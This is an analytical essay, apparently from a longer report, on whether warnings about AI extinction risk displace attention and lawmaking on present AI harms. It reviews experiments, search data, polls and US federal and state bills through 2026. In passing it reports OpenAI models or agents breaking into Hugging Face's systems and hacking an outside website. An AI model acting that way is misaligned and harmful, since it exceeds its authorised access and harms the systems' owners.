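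Richards and colleagues asked why extinction and AI's present harms could not both be priorities. They answered that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can settle on one subject. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that extinction might become that subject because hardly anyone disagrees about the survival of humanity, so it can seem neutral in a way that police surveillance or labour rights cannot.

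Scott Alexander doubted that worrying about one problem makes people worry less about another. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, he noted that nobody tells campaigners to stop worrying about police brutality because the police also fake evidence, or objects to pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia today. Borrowing from economics, he called two worries *complements* if worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other, as with the two kinds of police misconduct, and *substitutes* if it makes them worry less. The critics' argument requires short-term and long-term AI risk to be substitutes, which Alexander joked would make them the only such pair in the intellectual universe.

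His examples show that people rarely complain about competition between causes, which is weak evidence that causes don't compete. An editor can drop a story about a famine to make room for the Olympics even if nobody objects. Many newspaper reporters have a fixed beat, so a technology reporter's article on extinction may well replace another technology article. But newspapers can assign more reporters to a subject that readers suddenly care about, as many did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

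The covid-19 pandemic gave the whole world a new worry almost overnight, which made it a real test of whether one worry displaces another. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used surveys, Twitter and the news to track attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) reported that political scientists at Stony Brook University also found a drop in attention on Twitter. Critics can therefore be right that one threat draws public attention away from another, even if people report being just as worried in surveys. The parallel is loose, though, because covid and climate change are less closely related than two dangers of the same technology.

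### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that directly tested whether warnings about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

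In each experiment, the researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone.

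Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- *Capability* is how likely AI is to cause the described problem, or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood* is how probable the outcome is within ten years.
- *Impact* is how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

In Study 1 (February 2024), Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 (May) they asked 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom about those two separately. In Study 3 (June), they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

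The existential headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The displacement charge depends on what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines (β) | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
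| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The adjusted value is stricter because the project had 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some low P values by luck.

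Six of the seven estimates are positive, meaning that people who read about extinction rated immediate risks slightly higher, but only the first is clearly significant after adjustment. The negative estimate, from Study 2, gives some support to the displacement charge, since existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points out of ten. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3 did not replicate the drop.

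Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate extinction much higher than mass unemployment.

### How much the experiments rule out

Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results section, which says they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. To show that there is no effect, researchers have to decide what size of drop would be too small to matter, then show that their data exclude anything larger. Hoes and Gilardi report no such test. The P value for impact in Study 3 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large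 as Study 2's is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The average of the two results, weighted by number of participants, is a fall of about 0.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Half of Study 2's participants were British, while Study 3's were all American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while each person in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference, or chance, could explain the conflicting results.

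A larger problem is that reading five headlines is very different from living through years of coverage. By February 2024, all the participants, including the control group, had had nearly a year to hear scientists and executives warn about extinction. If that coverage had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected every group equally, and the experiment could not have detected it.

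The headlines in the experiment also didn't displace any other coverage. On a real front page, an article about extinction may replace one about tenant-screening software, so readers don't learn what the missing article would have told them. Estimating that loss would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate risks, rather than with people who read nothing.

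In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions that set agendas and distribute funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

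### Searches and followers

The 2023 forum post that Swoboda and colleagues relied on has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its author studied what people actually searched for over many months, but he could not assign anyone to a control group. He disclosed that he leans towards the safety side.

In one comparison of Google searches before, during and after the burst of extinction warnings in spring 2023, interest in "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" was higher afterwards. Interest in most of the prominent critics and their organisations also rose, though it fell slightly for the linguist Emily Bender and the Alan Turing Institute. But AI as a whole was becoming much more popular, so interest in these topics might have risen even further without the warnings.

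To separate the two influences, he used a simple causal model of searches since January 2022. He assumed that interest in a topic such as copyright depends on interest in existential risk, general interest in AI, and unmeasured factors. He also assumed that interest in existential risk depends on general interest in AI and a separate set of unmeasured factors. If the two sets of unmeasured factors are independent, any link between interest in existential risk and interest in the topic that remains after allowing for general interest in AI is the effect of interest in existential risk.

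The table gives six of his 14 results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic normally vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
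| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Two of the 14 intervals lie wholly below zero, two lie wholly above it, and the other ten include it. Searches for "copyright" are a poor measure because most have nothing to do with AI. The result for "AI ethics" is harder to dismiss, since that is the name of the critics' own field. The estimate for that term is small, but it is in the direction critics would predict.

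The positive results are less reassuring than they look. Bender often attacks talk of extinction, so people may have searched for her because they were following that debate rather than out of interest in the harms she studies.

The author accepted that his model was inaccurate. For example, a congressional hearing on both extinction and copyright could increase searches for each, which would appear in the model as an effect of one on the other. As a check, he tested whether interest in existential risk increased searches for well-known safety researchers. The estimated effect was positive for four of them, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but slightly negative for a fifth, Paul Christiano.

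He also counted Twitter followers and found that people who focus on present harms gained them at least as quickly during and after the warnings as before. Bender, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in followers at about that time. This is good evidence that the warnings did not drown out the best-known critics, whom journalists called for a response, but it is little evidence about groups they did not call, such as a tenants' group or a local privacy campaign.

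### News coverage and opinion polls

News articles in North America and Europe mention AI's societal risks far more often than its existential risks, so extinction does not appear to have taken over the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from six regions by the kinds of risk it mentioned. In North America, 50.9% of articles mentioned societal risks, 32.9% mentioned legal risks and risks to rights, and 6.7% mentioned existential risks. In Europe, 52.2% mentioned societal risks and 9.0% mentioned existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists put more weight than academic researchers on tangible harms such as misinformation.

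These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that catastrophic AI risk dominated the news. However, a passing mention in a business story and a front-page interview count equally, and the totals cannot show how many articles about present harms editors would have run without the coverage of catastrophic risk.

Polling over several years shows that concern about AI in daily life did not fall when the warnings about catastrophe began. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and was 52% again in 2026. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, was also spreading quickly, so nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed to the rise.

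A new wave of warnings came in September 2026. Newport's sceptical essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* describes a "tsunami of media attention" after Anthropic employees wrote that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This question is too broad to detect a shift in concern from one everyday harm to another, but overall pessimism about AI's effect on daily life persisted through a month of widely publicised warnings.

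People polled about both kinds of danger tend to support action on both. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 70% of voters favoured major fines or penalties for AI companies if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% favoured them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI tended to be more concerned about misinformation. That fits Alexander's idea that the two concerns are complements, but a general distrust of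 technology could produce both.

Survey respondents can easily say they worry about both catastrophe and present harms, but choosing priorities is harder. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most voters who think extinction is likely therefore seem to give that fear low priority, so it probably doesn't displace their concern about other harms.

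### What moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which worries would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They are concerned about catastrophic risk themselves, which makes their results more striking.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

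Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even at their peak around the May 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

The message test made people choose between messages, so it measured persuasion and cannot show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone care less about jobs. The results still complicate the charge, because a message that so few people find compelling is unlikely to capture the public's attention. But they also support a more practical complaint, that campaigners for AI regulation waste their chance to persuade people if they open with extinction.

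Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order in which risks are presented and the evidence for them matter. It describes focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script that began with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which conservatives did not find convincing. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and catastrophic risks then seemed plausible to people who had dismissed them as fearmongering.

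The groups were small, and the researchers were looking for a message that would build public support for safety rules. But the result suggests that present harms can make catastrophic risk more credible, the reverse of the effect critics worry about. Participants also supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### What the two sides may really disagree about

The search analysis concludes that the argument about distraction is itself a distraction. It argues that critics object to extinction risk because they think it isn't real, or that nobody can know whether it is, rather than because it lies in the future. By this reasoning, if everyone agreed that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a few decades, everyone would make it a priority. If the risk were minuscule, it would deserve no more attention from lawmakers than the Mayan doomsday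 prophecy.

He complained that neither side does enough to measure the harms it plays down, and that AI ethics critics seldom estimate the size of even the harms they emphasise. Expert opinion is too divided to help much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. Disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%) were almost level.

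Agreement about the size of the risks would narrow the dispute but not end it. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could still disagree about whether a senator should spend a day on pathogens or on credit scoring.

Another writer on the safety side suspected that the quarrel was about which group gains status. If governments act on extinction risk, they imply that the people who warned about it were right. Those people then gain respect and airtime for their other views, while prominent doubters such as Gebru lose some of both. He thought this explained why nobody objects to discussing both police corruption and police incompetence. The same people usually complain about both, so either subject raises their status. But an American on the left could naturally call military action against drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because the supporters of the two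 policies are usually political opponents.

The theory accounts for the bitterness of the dispute, but it is an opponent's guess about other people's motives. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that people who call catastrophic risk a distraction may not believe in it. A police reformer who didn't believe in demons would also call it a distraction if journalists kept asking her about demonic possession in the force. The writer answered that the reformer would be more diplomatic if she saw the demon-hunters as allies.

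He hoped to calm the quarrel by publicising how broad the support was. In a 2023 survey, Democrats, Republicans and Independents were within six percentage points of each other on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Calming the quarrel this way may be getting harder. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't measure a trend.

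If displacement means that critics of present harms lose standing, opinion polls don't measure it. A committee can hear only a few witnesses, and an evening news programme can interview only one or two guests. Critics could lose those places, and some influence over new laws, while the public remained as worried as ever about jobs and privacy.

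## Did catastrophic risk crowd present harms out of lawmaking?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian made the sharpest version of the charge about lawmaking time in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He said Congress had an extremely limited attention span for technology, and there was a sense that "we get one shot" before members moved on to something else. If he was right, a law on frontier models would use up the only chance to pass a technology law for years, even though voters can worry about bias and extinction at once.

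He had some reason for concern in October 2023. That April, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as AI's other effects. Analysts can do both, but Senate leaders have to choose which bills get floor time.

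If Venkatasubramanian's fear came true, there should be evidence of it in lawmakers' agendas, in the texts they wrote, and in what they passed and dropped. Dropped bills would be the best evidence. A clear case would be a bill on hiring software that had a sponsor and enough votes but was shelved by leaders to make time for a bill on frontier models.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about two weeks after Politico published Venkatasubramanian's remarks. An executive order doesn't use floor time in Congress, but this one is a good record of how an administration hearing from both camps divided its attention.

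| Harm addressed | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Developers had to report very large training runs (above 10²⁶ operations) and the results of their safety tests; standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA; studies of AI's role in biological and chemical weapons and of models that anyone can download |
| Both | Guidelines for testing models; risk assessments for critical infrastructure; methods of labelling AI-generated content |
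| Present harms | Guidance against discrimination in federal contractors' hiring, tenant screening and public benefits; a report on AI in criminal justice; principles on job losses and workplace surveillance; a review of the personal data agencies buy; a safety programme for AI in health care; safeguards for the government's own AI |
| Neither | Easier visas for AI specialists; shared computing power for researchers; measures to promote competition |

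The order gave more of its text to present harms than to catastrophic risk. Joy Buolamwini had complained that same month that talk of hypothetical catastrophes was shifting resources and legislative attention away from present harms, but she welcomed the order as quite comprehensive.

A critic could still object that the order treated the two subjects differently in law. The reporting duty bound private companies because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act. Most of the provisions on discrimination told agencies to write guidance or encouraged independent regulators to use powers they already had. The main exception was the government's own use of AI. Rules that the White House budget office issued in March 2024 gave agencies until December to add safeguards to systems that affected people's rights, or stop using them.

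President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting duty routine but never finalized it. The safeguards for government AI partly survived, because the budget office's replacement memo of April 2025 kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses.

### Nine forums and a roadmap

Chuck Schumer's Senate inquiry comes closer to testing the "one shot" argument, because it was meant to lead to legislation. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed AI Insight Forums. They published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees.

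| Forum | Date in 2023 | What the roadmap did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening forum | 13 September | No section of its own |
| US innovation in AI | 24 October | Called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending |
| The workforce | 1 November | Encouraged bills on training and retraining |
| High-impact uses, such as hiring, lending and health care | 1 November | Restated that existing civil rights and consumer laws apply; asked committees to look for gaps |
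| Elections and democracy | 8 November | Encouraged labels and other ways to trace AI-generated content |
| Privacy and liability | 8 November | Supported a strong federal privacy law |
| Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 29 November | Asked committees to consider disclosure rules and protection for people's likenesses |
| Safeguarding against AI risks | 6 December | Asked when the government should require tests before a model's release |
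| National security | 6 December | Covered military AI, weapons risks and export controls; asked for a better definition of human-level general AI |

Five of the nine forums dealt mainly with present harms. The eighth dealt most clearly with catastrophe, and its guests included Janet Haven of Data & Society as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the scientists best known for warning about extinction.

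Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, see the forums as a channel for the safety side's influence. They note that Senator Martin Heinrich took on an Open Philanthropy fellow before Schumer chose the senator to help lead the inquiry. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice even without the fellow. The list of topics shows no sign that the safety side influenced the programme.

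The roadmap disappointed many of the people who make the displacement charge. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech complained in a shadow report that months of private meetings had produced large subsidies and very little protection for the public. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said the roadmap read as if OpenAI's chief executive and industry lobbyists had written it. These groups had good grounds for complaint, since $32 billion a year was by far the roadmap's most definite proposal. In their account, the industry's growth crowded out civil rights. Safety advocates got a request that committees study when testing should be compulsory.

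### The privacy and civil rights bills that failed

Bills that predate the extinction warnings are the most useful for testing the charge. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have banned companies from using personal data in discriminatory ways and required the largest to assess their algorithms' effects. It never reached the floor, mainly because Californians, including the speaker, Nancy Pelosi, feared it would weaken their state's privacy law. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and hardly anyone in Congress was talking about extinction.

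A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, appeared in April 2024. By June its sponsors had removed the sections on civil rights and algorithms to win over Republicans, and civil rights groups then withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected, and the committee cancelled its vote on 27 June. Venkatasubramanian had wanted Congress to pass this sort of bill. It failed because of disputes over state law, private lawsuits and civil rights, two of which were already familiar from 2022, though catastrophic risk was prominent at the time.

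Bills aimed at algorithmic discrimination have done worse. Democrats have introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, and Senator Edward Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in December 2025. Neither had received a floor vote by the end of 2025. Even modest bills with sponsors from both parties often stall. As of February 2026, one such bill, against AI impersonation scams, had not moved past introduction, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills.

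Congress did pass one notable law on a present harm, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House approved it 409 to 2. A narrow bill with sympathetic victims could therefore pass while catastrophic risk was on the agenda, but the act does not help tenants whose landlords use biased screening programs.

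### What the states passed

State legislatures have passed many more laws. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state laws related to AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which uses different counting rules, counted around 100 measures from 38 states in 2025. Deepfakes were one of the most common subjects. Five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and 15 more passed them that year.

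Laws on frontier developers were rare by comparison. No state enacted one in 2024. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm. His office said he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how sponsors then shifted from liability towards transparency, and named bills in California, New York and Michigan as the three most significant. The California and New York bills became law by the end of 2025. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. New York's law on AI in advertising took effect the following month.

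Frontier laws made up about 1% of state measures in 2024 and 2025. The exact share means little because the two trackers count differently, and both give a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that lets people sue. Many of the other laws concern government agencies' own use of AI and don't address a harm. Still, frontier bills clearly did not stop the states from legislating on present harms.

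Counts of laws also don't show what would have passed without the debate over frontier AI. Suppose a state passes 10 laws on present harms one year and 20 the next, when it also passes its first frontier law. Without the frontier debate, it might have passed 25 in the second year, if that debate used up hearings and staff time, or only 15, if the debate made lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in general. The record would look the same in both cases. ChatGPT's popularity also makes these counts hard to interpret, as it did the search data and the polls. Trackers also miss any bill that was never written because the only aide who understood AI was busy.

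California's record looks the most like displacement. In the last week of August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047 and let AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, lapse without a final vote. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law and two weeks later vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. Another discrimination bill had to wait for the 2026 session.

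The earlier history of AB 2930 weakens that interpretation. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had introduced a similar bill in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, and it had died in committee. Businesses fought both versions. Virginia had no prominent frontier bill, but when its legislature passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination in early 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it as a burden on business. Colorado enacted a discrimination law in May 2024, while the extinction debate was active. These are only a few cases, but business opposition explains them better than competition from frontier bills does.

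### Narayanan's change of mind

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent AI sceptic, had been among those who warned that talk of catastrophic risk would distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments with headlines in 2025, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had already said so in talks and on podcasts.

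The experiments tested whether catastrophic risk distracts individuals from present harms. He treated distraction among the coalitions of advocates that shape policy as a separate question, and he thought events had supported neither claim. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since the 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

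His reversal is credible because he had nothing obvious to gain by it. But an executive order can run to a hundred pages, so two groups can both benefit from one and still compete for a single amendment or for committee time. A stricter test is whether each side would protect the other's laws when it could trade them away.

### The fight over state AI laws

That chance came with federal pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the measure to make compliance a condition of certain federal broadband funding.

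The moratorium threatened laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring as well as the frontier AI bills then pending in California and New York, so it drew opposition from people who seldom agree. They included 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups, unions, musicians, civil rights organisations, and AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Both camps gained directly, since Colorado and Illinois kept their laws against algorithmic discrimination and California and New York were free to pass their frontier laws later that year.

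In this first fight, everyone was defending their own laws, so neither side had to give anything up to cooperate. Later proposals threatened the two sides unequally. An executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism. The next big proposal in Congress, the Great American AI Act, mostly endangered the safety side's laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers but would leave general laws and rules for companion chatbots in place.

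In return, the draft offered the safety side a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption made it "net-negative as written". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it, ArcaMax reported, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. If DLA Piper was right, the draft never threatened many of those state laws, so Steinhauser may have been citing a popular cause to defend his own. Either way, he publicly argued for keeping state laws on present harms.

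On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced another, smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). FAI, a think tank that supported the bill, said it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. Groups concerned with hiring or housing could have accepted this and let safety advocates lose their state laws.

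In September the proposed bargain became much more attractive to the safety side. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI firms, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Two days later, 20 organisations asked the Senate's leaders for binding standards, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. All of them endorsed the claim that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

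This fits Narayanan's account well. Consumer groups endorsed the safety side's central worry, and safety groups resisted a deal that would have given them federal power but weakened state laws. But the letter lists child safety rules for chatbots and whistleblower protection as further measures that deserve attention, and does not mention discrimination or privacy. The coalition that formed around catastrophic risk included consumer advocates, but the best-known AI ethics critics, such as DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, did not sign the letter.

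By late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost their fight for pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut, though their trade group was still pressing for a single national rulebook.

### Three frontier bills at the end of 2026

The proposals before Congress in December 2026 give critics better support for the charge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious contenders, all concerned with frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

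| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for developers | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
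| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

None of the three is mainly about discrimination, privacy or working conditions. MONITOR would also create the kind of licensing that Deborah Raji warned in 2023 would entrench the largest companies. A critic could reasonably say that Congress is at last preparing to use its one chance to regulate AI, and will use it on frontier models. Loi and colleagues suggest how this might happen. They write that work on each kind of harm could in theory inform work on the other, but that this breaks down when one side treats extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now.

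The weakness of this reading is that none of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. According to the September headline on Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House did pass a bill on 16 September about the effect of data centres on energy costs, a present harm that many voters notice on their utility bills.

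Venkatasubramanian's prediction was also wrong in one respect, because Congress kept paying attention to AI after its first burst of interest. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Their attention can still lapse at bad times. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found the Senate in recess when news broke that another group of OpenAI agents had hacked an outside website. But Congress now seems to lack agreement rather than interest, and both kinds of bill need agreement to pass.

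The sponsors of frontier bills have also continued to address present harms. In February the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) announced a bill that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. In June Schiff's office (2026) announced another that would require chatbot providers to commission yearly child safety audits and alert parents when a child is at risk of imminent harm. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles for both catastrophic risks and other AI harms in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Proposals are an imperfect guide to what senators will fight for, and if Schiff can get only one of his bills to the floor in 2027, his choice will be better evidence of his priorities than these announcements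 are.

### Did AI ethics hold back the safety side?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction very seriously, made the reverse charge in 2025, arguing that AI ethics was "poisoning the well" for AI safety. In his view, the Trump administration and many people in Congress had come to hate the word "safety" because they associated it with campaigns about bias, but they would listen to concerns about existential risk once someone had the chance to explain them separately.

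The repeal of Biden's executive order gives him some support. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. When Trump did, the reporting duty for frontier developers ended along with the civil rights provisions. In June 2025 his administration dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, told officials to remove references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidelines on AI risk, but to keep testing frontier models for cyber and biological dangers.

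The same events can be interpreted differently, because work on present harms suffered at least as much and was the part that the Action Plan cut. Many Republicans also had reasons to oppose frontier rules that had nothing to do with AI ethics, such as competition with China and a dislike of regulation. Trump was still calling AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026, weeks before he signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with the heads of AI companies. Bullock dates the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. If he is right, a demonstration of danger helped the safety side more than its distance from AI ethics had.

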